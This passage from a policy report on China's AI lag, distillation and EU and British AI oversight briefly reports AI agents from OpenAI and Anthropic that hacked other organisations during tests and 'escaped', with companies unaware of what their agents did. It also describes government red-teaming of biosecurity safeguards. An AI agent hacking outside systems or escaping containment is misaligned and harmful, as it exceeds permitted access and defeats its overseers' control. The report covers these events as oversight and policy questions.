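Measuring the lag in months also has a weakness, because each month represents a bigger difference in what the models can do when AI improves faster. A six-month lag is a gap of 7 index points if models improve by 14 points a year, but 14 points if they improve by 28. At the faster rate, users would notice that the follower's model was much worse than the leader's, even with the same six-month lag. Thezvi made this point about Kimi K3, which he thought was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but at a time when more was happening each month.

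### Unreleased models and interested parties

All these estimates compare released models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in June and releases it in July. The lag is three months by release date but five by completion date.

Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading American companies don't always release their best models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so comparisons based on releases don't include it. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but they have less reason to, since a company that is behind gains more from showing quickly that it has caught up.

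Training models to do well on the tests also makes the gap look smaller, but only if Chinese companies do it more than American ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes it as standard practice across the industry, with many companies buying training data that resembles the tests they are behind on. It adds that two of Anthropic's models had mixed reputations among users despite excellent scores. Even so, Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed ones. Estimates of the gap based on public tests are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

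Most of the organizations that publish these figures have a stake in what they show. DeepSeek and Z.ai want customers, and China Daily belongs to the Chinese state. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI is also a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart from the spring shows the gap widening while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding fairly steady.

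It isn't clear which way such an agenda would bias the results. An official who wants foreign customers to buy American models would like the gap to look large, but one who wants tighter export controls might prefer it to look small. CAISI's results also agree with AISI's where they overlap. Both found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, using separate sets of hacking tasks. AISI works closely with CAISI, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. But CAISI reported a lag of only four months in hacking, which an agency trying to exaggerate the American lead would be unlikely to publish.

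### The range

The evidence from the first half of 2026 supports a lag of about four to eight months for released models on broad tests. The four-month estimate requires Epoch's generous rule, while Epoch's stricter methods give six or seven months. The claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro is two months behind depends on tests that its developer chose, and the claim that Kimi K3 is a couple of weeks behind seems to rest on its high rank when it came out.

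The lag in late November is less certain. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is the best starting point, but it doesn't account for Fable 5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Six to nine months seems reasonable. The upper end is based on a forecast and on an index that had just changed.

Someone who needs a single number for China's lag could use seven months. But the measurements aren't good enough to support a plan that would work if the lag were seven months and fail if it were four or nine.

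## China's chance of being first, and its importance if it is second

In February 2023 the blogger Julian Hazell published an assessment of how much China matters in the development of transformative AI. He called it a relatively shallow dive, but he gave a probability for each conclusion, so we can compare his conclusions with what has happened since.

| Hazell's claim | His confidence | Since then |
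|---|---|---|
| China is overhyped as an AI superpower | 60% | Probably right in 2023: China took 14 months to pass GPT-4 |
| Its research is less impressive than headlines suggest | 75% | Hard to judge, because he named no test |
| Hardware and the pull of other countries on top researchers are two of its biggest hurdles | 60% | Right about hardware, mostly right about researchers |
| The United States is much more likely to be first | 70% | Undecided, though every frontier model since has been American |
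| China still deserves watching | 90% | Right |
| China could matter in second or third place, perhaps only a year or two behind, though the gap will probably grow | 65% | Right that it could be close, wrong so far about the gap growing |

After a reader pointed out that the last row combined three claims, Hazell gave each a probability: 90% that China would matter in second or third place, 90% that second place would mean a lag of only a year or two, and 80% that the gap would grow. The third claim has been the least accurate, because China's lag peaked in May 2024 and has been shorter since.

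A commenter also objected to Hazell's 70% probability that the United States was "much more likely" to build the technology first, because "much more likely" is vague. If the United States and China are the only contenders, it could mean odds of three to one, which leaves China a 25% chance, or 20 to one, which leaves China less than 5%. The commenter also couldn't tell whether the 70% applied in general or only if transformative AI arrived within 5 to 15 years, and suggested giving a plain probability for each case. Hazell agreed that he should have written the claims with the numbers in mind.

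### Chips

The main reason to expect the United States to stay ahead is compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* relies on an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, IFP thinks this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

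If every doubling of compute produces the same amount of progress, each of the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. Other estimates of the compute gap then imply shorter leads. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American advantage at roughly seven times, which would mean a lead of nine months. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. That fivefold advantage would mean a lead of seven or eight months. IFP's figure is higher partly because it compares leading companies, while the other two compare countries.

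How a country divides its chips also matters. The AI Futures Project thought Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, a difference worth almost 13 months by the same rule. But if China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, and a leading American company with 15% to 20% would be only two or three months ahead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China begins to do this in 2026. There is little sign of it so far. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, from September, describes five Chinese companies that each publish new models every few months.

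Chinese companies can get around some American restrictions. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that, according to the White House, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Renting chips abroad may soon become harder.

China's long-term position in AI depends heavily on whether it can make its own chips. Huawei designs some that are almost as good as Nvidia's older H100, but the AI Futures Project says they need wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes wafers too, but with lower yields and worse performance. The AI Futures Project expects China to produce significant numbers of homegrown chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces them well. The controls may also have made China try harder. A scholar at the Harvard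 Kennedy School argues that, because of them, Chinese companies had to build their own technology or accept that they had lost.

China's chance of being first depends on when somebody builds transformative AI. The AI Futures Project, which expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, agrees that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s instead.

### Distillation

Chinese companies are surprisingly close to the frontier given how little compute they have. One explanation is that they train their models on the outputs of American ones. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through more than 16 million interactions, using over 24,000 accounts. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these interactions and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model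 writes and tests software on its own. ChinaTalk also reports that a campaign by Alibaba, which came to light in September, involved 151 million exchanges.

IFP estimates that distillation makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months that China should lose through its shortage of compute. That would leave China 6.5 months behind, close to the average of seven months that Epoch AI measured. The match gives the estimate some support, but IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and the true figure could easily be a few months higher or lower.

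ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A company that waits a few months can cheaply buy the training data that its rivals paid a premium for, and can copy methods that others have shown to work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about how it worked.

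Distillation probably does more to make China a close second than to make it first. As a Chinese company approached the frontier, it would have less to copy, and once in front it would have to find the next improvement itself. The money it had saved by copying might help it do that.

American companies are trying to stop others from distilling their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for users who seem to be extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now get 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Nobody outside the companies seems to have checked either figure, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as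 training data.

Coding is especially hard to protect. A programmer who uses Claude has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese company can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning. If the defences worked perfectly and nothing else changed, IFP's estimates would put China about 13 months behind. A smaller increase in that lag seems more likely.

People disagree about how much of China's success comes from copying. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, says Chinese companies have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique and objects to Americans describing it as theft. Both could be right, since using a common technique can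 still break a company's terms of service. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University accepts that distillation helped but says Chinese companies are also making real innovations.

### Whether China's leaders are trying to be first

China is less likely to develop transformative AI first if its government isn't trying to. Chan, who testified to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, thinks Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about artificial general intelligence (AGI). DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building AGI, but they are exceptions in an industry that is short of compute and capital.

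The difference shows up in official vocabulary. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, contrasts the American idea of artificial general intelligence with what China calls "general AI", a system with broad abilities. The Chinese idea emphasizes goals such as making factories more productive.

This lowers China's chance of being first, but perhaps not by much. This report defines transformative AI by its effects, so a country could build it while trying to improve its factories. According to The Freedom Frequency, some Chinese researchers believe that combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than the American approach of improving only the models. If they are right, China could be first to build one kind of transformative AI while trailing in another.

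China's leaders could also change their minds about self-training AI. Xi Jinping has called for technological monitoring and emergency response systems, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes China as resisting AI that trains itself beyond human control. Yet CNAS (2026) reports MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If an American company showed that self-training AI was within reach, Xi might decide that not having it was the greater danger.

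### Six perceptions that make China look closer

Zilan Qian argues that Americans think China is winning, or soon will be, because of six supposed strengths: talent, electricity, data, commercialization, open-weight usage and diffusion. She thinks many of these have little to do with progress at the frontier, and that people exaggerate them by treating ambitions as achievements, resources as capabilities, and a few examples as typical.

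The usual evidence that China is drawing AI talent back from the United States is a handful of famous researchers who went home, such as Yang Zhilin, who now runs Moonshot AI. Qian replies that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and can offer less compute for experiments. The best response to Qian is that fewer researchers are now coming to the United States. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Both figures can be true if the researchers who came earlier are staying but far fewer are following them. That would hurt the United States slowly, so it matters more if transformative AI is ten years away than if it is two.

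China leads the United States in electricity. In 2025 it added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added 54. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power is no use to an AI company without chips. She is right as long as chips are scarcer than power. If China solved its chip problem, it could build data centres much faster than the United States, which is why The Freedom Frequency argues that China would then have almost every other advantage.

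Qian thinks Chinese and American companies start from much the same, mostly Western, internet data, despite the argument that the Chinese government's extensive surveillance gives China more to train on. Her reasons are that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that Chinese platforms are reluctant to share their data. Raw data also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate that by late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will use only 7% of their combined compute for pre-training, the stage that relies on raw data, down from 67% in early 2024. They use more than half for later training on specialised data, and China's industry for producing such data is at a very early stage. Someone who thinks China is catching up could reply that distillation supplies some of this data, and that Chinese factories could supply more if AI had to learn about the physical world.

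The other three perceptions are about what happens after somebody has built a model. Qian says they come from a worry that the United States' only advantage is its lead at the frontier, and that it would lose everything by giving up that lead. Her general objection applies most clearly to these three, because selling or spreading a model doesn't make the next one better.

China can still have indirect effects. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists several motives, and one is to undermine the revenue of the American companies at the frontier. If cheap Chinese models took enough customers, those companies could afford less compute. On diffusion, the Harvard scholar argues that leading in language models doesn't automatically put AI into factories. That takes local governments, investors and manufacturers willing to try industrial robots, and China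 has all of them. This is a good argument that China could gain more from AI than its lag suggests, but not that it will be the first to build transformative AI.

### Forecasts

Very few people have published an explicit probability that China will be first. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a forecasting question with 61 participants, gave Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. That left 26% for everyone else, including Meta, xAI and every Chinese company, so the forecasters must have put China's chance below 26%.

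A betting market covers a narrower question. In May 2026, the price on Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* implied an 8% chance, though hardly anyone was trading. The market is about first place on Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Fortune (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 39 points in March, down from more than 300 in May 2023. On the scale that such rankings normally use, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, compared with 85% for a 300-point lead. A Chinese model could take first place on Arena for a few weeks without being close to transformative AI.

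Most other forecasts are in words rather than numbers. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thought China unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States on its desired timeline and likely to be a close second. The older post *China-AI forecasts* called a meaningful Chinese challenge "very unlikely" without major political reform, because countries without the rule of law rarely become rich. One commenter replied that China would build its own general AI within about a year of an American company doing so, even without stealing the model. The last two predictions are compatible, and neither gives a probability of China being first.

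Some forecasters predict how long China will take to reach a given level of AI capability. The blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap, as opposed to the backward-looking gap that people usually measure. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in February 2027, while a co-founder of Zhipu AI promised one before the end of 2026. Such forecasts help predict when a dangerous ability will spread, but not who will lead, since American companies will have advanced further by then.

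### From a lag to a probability

A simple model can turn a lead into a chance of losing it. The version below is only illustrative. Suppose the United States leads by L months, and the lead then drifts at random, with no tendency to grow or shrink. After T years the changes add up to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ√T months. The chance that China is ahead at that date is

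Φ(−L / (σ√T)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Taking L as 7 and σ as 6, the value after two years is −7 / 8.49, or −0.82, and about 20% of the curve lies below that.

| American lead now | China ahead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 32% | 38% |
| 7 months | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| 9 months | 7% | 14% | 25% |

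The last row adjusts for American companies waiting longer to release their best models, which ChinaTalk estimates hides about two months of the lead.

The table gives the chance that China is ahead on a particular date. The chance that it has been ahead at some point by then is twice as high, or about 24%, 41% and 60% for the 7-month row, because once China catches up, each country is equally likely to be ahead at the end of the period. The table's figures apply to who builds transformative AI first, with T as the number of years until somebody builds it. Anthropic expects that to happen by 2028, in which case a 7-month US lead gives China about a 20% chance of being first.

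Nobody knows the right value of σ. If it were 3 instead of 6, China's chance of being ahead after two years would fall from 20% to 5%. Six may well be too high. Starting from a 7-month lead, the model gives China an even chance of getting ahead at some point within three years, but from 2023 to 2025 the lag never fell below four months. That is only weak evidence, since China would stay behind half the time even if the model were right. But if drafting becomes less useful as a follower catches up, the last few months of the lead should be harder to close, which the model doesn't account for.

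Over longer periods, a steady trend matters more than the random drift. If defences against distillation widened the lead by two months a year, China's chance after five years would be 10% instead of 30%. If better Chinese chips narrowed the lead by two months a year, that chance would be 59%.

If somebody builds transformative AI by the end of 2028, a 10–20% chance that China is first seems reasonable. For the 2030s, almost any figure from 10% to a little over half is defensible, depending mainly on what one assumes about Chinese chips.

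A country with those odds will probably come second, so its importance depends heavily on what it can do from second place. Suppose, in the formula from earlier in this report, that China has a 15% chance of being first and the United States is the only other contender. If governance working through China could affect an American project even a fifth as much as a Chinese one, more than half of China's importance would come from the cases where it comes second.

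### Publishing the weights

If China is second, its most important power may be to release its models for anyone to download. Moonshot AI has done this with Kimi K3, and other Chinese companies have done it with most of their best models. If China is six months behind in a dangerous skill such as hacking, anyone with the right hardware can have that skill about six months after the leading American company develops it.

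Hardware limits who can run Kimi K3. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far too much for a home computer. But a government, a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent enough machines.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, but Moonshot AI couldn't do the same with Kimi K3 because users have their own copies. They can also remove the safeguards from those copies. An American safety rule that keeps a dangerous model private therefore works only until a follower matches that model and publishes its own.

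Many people already depend on Chinese weights. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. The Japanese company Rakuten used DeepSeek V3 to build Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch, with help from a government programme. Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

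Webster argues that this gives China a lead of its own. Some users need a strong model they can run on their own machines without anyone's permission, and a closed American model can't meet that need, however capable it is.

The Chinese government could stop companies from releasing model weights openly at any time, and it has sent mixed signals about whether it will. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan reads Xi's July speech as a restatement of existing support for open source. But Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*, says that officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their weights. Regulation has delayed releases before. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote their first rules on generative AI. Regulators still require many tests before a release, though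 companies spend most of that effort on political and social content. Adding a serious test for hacking or biological weapons to this system would be easier than building a new system from nothing.

That makes release policy a good target for anyone who wants to influence China. Changing it requires one government to revise an existing procedure, and the change would matter whether or not China ever took the lead.

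### Pressure on the leader

A close follower also affects how cautious the leader thinks it can be. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as arriving in June, while Washington was arguing about AI safety and officials still disagreed about how to measure the risks of American models.

Some of the pressure comes from people who benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". Some of these people no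 doubt believe the argument, but it persuades officials whether or not China is close, much as fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project after the German programme had stalled.

China's releases also affect American companies. Zuckerberg has called for fewer barriers to open models so that American ones can compete, and Nvidia has published the weights of its Nemotron 3.5. If more American companies followed, powerful models would spread faster, and China would have helped cause that without building the best model. So someone who wants American companies to be more careful has a reason to help measure China's AI capabilities accurately, since exaggerating the threat makes the downsides of caution look larger than they are.

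### Writing the rules

In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, and China wants many more countries to join. China has also outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through groups it leads or has a key role in, such as BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

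Chatham House argues that few governments would listen to China's ideas about AI rules if it had no impressive models to offer. Those models don't have to be the best, because a government that can't afford the leading American models, or fears that Washington might cut off access to them, may prefer a free Chinese model that is six months behind.

WAICO's influence on transformative AI is unproven. Its members have promised to cooperate but haven't agreed on what a company may train or publish. Sheehan says it is unclear how much the training will achieve. The United States isn't a member, so WAICO can't bind the companies at the frontier. Global rules would also be incomplete without China, as Webster points out. For example, an agreement to keep models with dangerous hacking skills private would fail within months if Chinese companies kept publishing such models.

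Any such agreement would need people whom both governments trust to test models. China's nearest equivalent to AISI and CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions launched in early 2025. Its value to the rest of the world will depend on whether Chinese regulators listen to it before a company publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

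## The European Union and Britain: rules and testing without a leading developer

The European Union has about 450 million people and 16% of the world's economic output, but it has produced none of the frontier models since 2023. Companies that want to sell AI there have to follow EU law wherever they train their models, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't. The EU is therefore a good test of the first-builder argument, which implies that a country or bloc with little chance of being first hardly matters.

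Britain also lacks a leading developer if we count Google DeepMind as American. It has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Most of its influence over developers comes from its AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff test models, sometimes before release.

### The 2022 debate

In 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing the most good with limited resources, debated whether people worried about advanced AI should work on EU policy.

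Supporters relied mainly on the Brussels Effect, the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two. Apple, for example, put USB-C sockets on iPhones worldwide after the EU required a common charger. The effect is de jure when other governments copy the law, as Brazil did with much of the EU's data protection regulation.

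They also thought the timing was good because officials were deciding what words such as "accuracy" and "robustness" would mean in law, and those definitions might shape the industry for 15 to 30 years. Only about five people in the effective altruism movement worked full-time on EU AI policy, so one more person might have had a lot of influence.

*Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, a post on the same forum, adds that the EU could be a testing ground, letting legislators elsewhere see which rules work and which anger companies before writing their own. It still says the EU was probably getting enough attention already.

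Sceptics replied that the EU was not an AI superpower. Only 10 of the 74 projects on one list of attempts to build artificial general intelligence were in the EU, and they were far from the best funded. This is good reason to think the EU won't build it first, but it only slightly weakens the argument for the Brussels Effect, which depends on foreign companies wanting European customers.

The military objection is stronger. The EU has no equivalent of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and little say over other countries' armies. The final version of the AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If the American government took over a leading project, EU law might stop applying to it just as the most important decisions came up.

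Some sceptics feared that EU rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because American companies have more European revenue to lose. The concern matters most if alignment turns out to be easy, since the main question is then who controls the technology. If alignment is hard, making the leader more careful could be worth losing a few months of its lead.

Others thought EU laws would come too late if transformative AI was less than about five years away. The AI Act did take more than five years to go from the Commission's first proposal to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

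Perhaps the most perceptive contribution came from a commenter on a related post, who pointed out that a company has to meet EU standards to sell there, but not during research, where the commenter thought the biggest dangers were. In 2026 this became the main legal question in the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How a rule in Brussels could change a model in California

Suppose the EU requires developers to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to reduce the risk if it could. For that rule to make a model built in California safer, six things have to be true:

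- The company offers the model in Europe. It could avoid the rule by keeping the model for its own staff or by leaving Europe out, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.
- The rule requires something that the company wasn't going to do anyway.
- Officials can tell whether the company has done it.
- The company would lose more by refusing than by complying.
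- The company changes the model for everyone instead of making a European version.
- The change reduces the risk and doesn't just produce more documents.

Whether a company makes a separate European version of a model depends on the rule. It can easily label AI-generated images for European users alone. But if it has to remove dangerous biology from the training data, a separate European version would mean training the model twice. Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that building separate products is so impractical that a rule about selling AI in Europe can in effect be a rule about how to develop it.

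The cost of refusing to comply depends on the penalty. The AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion, for example, could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If the company saw a one-in-three chance of that fine, its expected loss from refusing would be €500 million. If complying would delay its next model by a month and cost it €1 billion, it would lose less by ignoring the rule.

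But the Commission can also take a model off the European market, and losing that market entirely would cost the company €10 billion a year. That threat is much bigger but would be harder to carry out, because European customers would lose the model and the American government might retaliate.

If each of the six conditions were independent and 80% likely, all six would hold only 26% of the time. The EU could still matter more through American models than through its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that working through the EU would improve the odds of a good outcome by 2 percentage points if an American company is first and all six conditions hold. If the United States has an 85% chance of being first, the expected gain is 0.26 × 0.85 × 2, or 0.44 points. If the EU has a 1% chance of being first, and working through it could then improve the odds by 10 points, the expected gain from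 its own models is only 0.1 points. A rule that fails three times out of four can therefore account for most of an actor's importance.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but the part most relevant to transformative AI covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, this part has required developers to document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, but few of those models will still be near the frontier by then.

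Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that these developers must address, including:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents;
- loss of control;
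- hacking;
- harmful manipulation.

They must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, mentions three more duties in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026): having outside experts test the model, monitoring it after release and reporting incidents.

A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act, but the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send non-signatories more requests for information (Christoph,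 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary;
- order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

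Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also says that if a developer offers to deal with a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This power may prove more useful than a fine, because it could change how a company works without years of litigation.

In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says it would rather hold technical discussions with developers than use any of these powers. It also says that one important thing would not change in August.

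### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early October, the Commission had confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies, and Virkkunen said they included several Chinese companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

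So the Commission is applying the law to Chinese developers too, but they may have less reason to obey it. A company that gives its models away and earns almost nothing in Europe has little to lose there, and it couldn't recall published weights even if the Commission ordered it to. The fear that EU law would burden American companies more than Chinese ones therefore still seems reasonable.

The hardest cases so far concern the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other organisations during tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Financial Express) reports that both companies briefed the Commission in July, before its powers began. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the Commission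 asked both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information. There was still no public record of the Commission fining a developer under these rules, ordering a change to a model or taking one off the market.

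The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before release. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

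The choice of interpretation matters a great deal because a company might use its most capable model only to speed up its own research, and a leader could pull permanently ahead that way. If the Act doesn't apply until release, the Commission could do little about such a model, however dangerous it was.

The Commission also has few staff for this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 people across the whole AI Office work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

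EU enforcement is slow even with more staff. When the Commission gained powers over large social media platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The leading AI model has recently changed about every seven weeks, so seven models could take the lead during a year-long case.

### Whether any developer has changed its practice

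There seems to be no public evidence that a company has trained a frontier model differently, or held one back, because of the AI Act. The Act's clearest effects are on what companies tell officials.

Virkkunen says OpenAI and Anthropic have filed incident reports with the AI Office, as the Act requires. But she says that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing. Companies' reports will therefore leave out any incidents they haven't noticed.

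Some companies have also offered access to their models. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* describes OpenAI as the first to offer the Commission its newest model, while Anthropic had met officials at least four times without making a similar offer. But Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both offers came before August, when the Commission could start to demand access. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the offers, but the companies may also have wanted goodwill, or help finding weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

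The Commission says it has held discussions with developers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. It hasn't named a developer that changed anything as a result. Some may have made changes without announcing them, because a company would have little reason to publicize that it improved a safety test after meeting the Commission.

Safety frameworks are harder to attribute. The Code asks companies to write down how they will handle severe risks, much as California's transparency law does. Leicht isn't sure the European version adds much to the Californian one. But if California's legislators took ideas from the EU, it deserves some credit for both. The two could also be similar without any such borrowing, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before either set of rules existed.

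OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, around the time the Commission's powers began. The hacking incidents are enough to explain the pauses, and nothing public suggests that EU law played a part.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. By then it had more than 100 technical staff, nearly three times as many people as the EU's evaluation unit had in the summer of 2026.

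AISI can test models before release because companies agree to it. In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the public could use them. AISI needs no permission to test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, but it gets the model at the same time as everyone else.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI's testers had been attacking the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of those safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed, and they sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said some of these reports led it to fix its software, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain the programs that screen for dangerous content.

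This is better evidence of a government changing a developer's product than anything the AI Act has produced so far. But it comes from the company's own account, and the changes were more to the safeguards around the models than to the models themselves. Someone else might have found the same weaknesses. American government testers also examined ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day.

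No British law lets AISI demand a model, delay a release or order a company to fix a fault. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given AISI such access. Companies have cooperated more since then, but if testers find something serious, a company weeks from a release with a rival close behind will be the least willing to wait.

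The EU and Britain could make up for each other's weaknesses. The AI Act requires outside testing, and Britain's AISI has staff who know how to do it. If the Commission treated AISI's findings as evidence, a company that ignored them would risk its European sales.

### Whether middle powers should try to steer development

A middle power is a country other than the United States or China that has real economic or diplomatic weight. In January 2026, Leicht argued that middle powers can't steer the development of frontier AI, and that people worried about AI safety should stop asking them to try.

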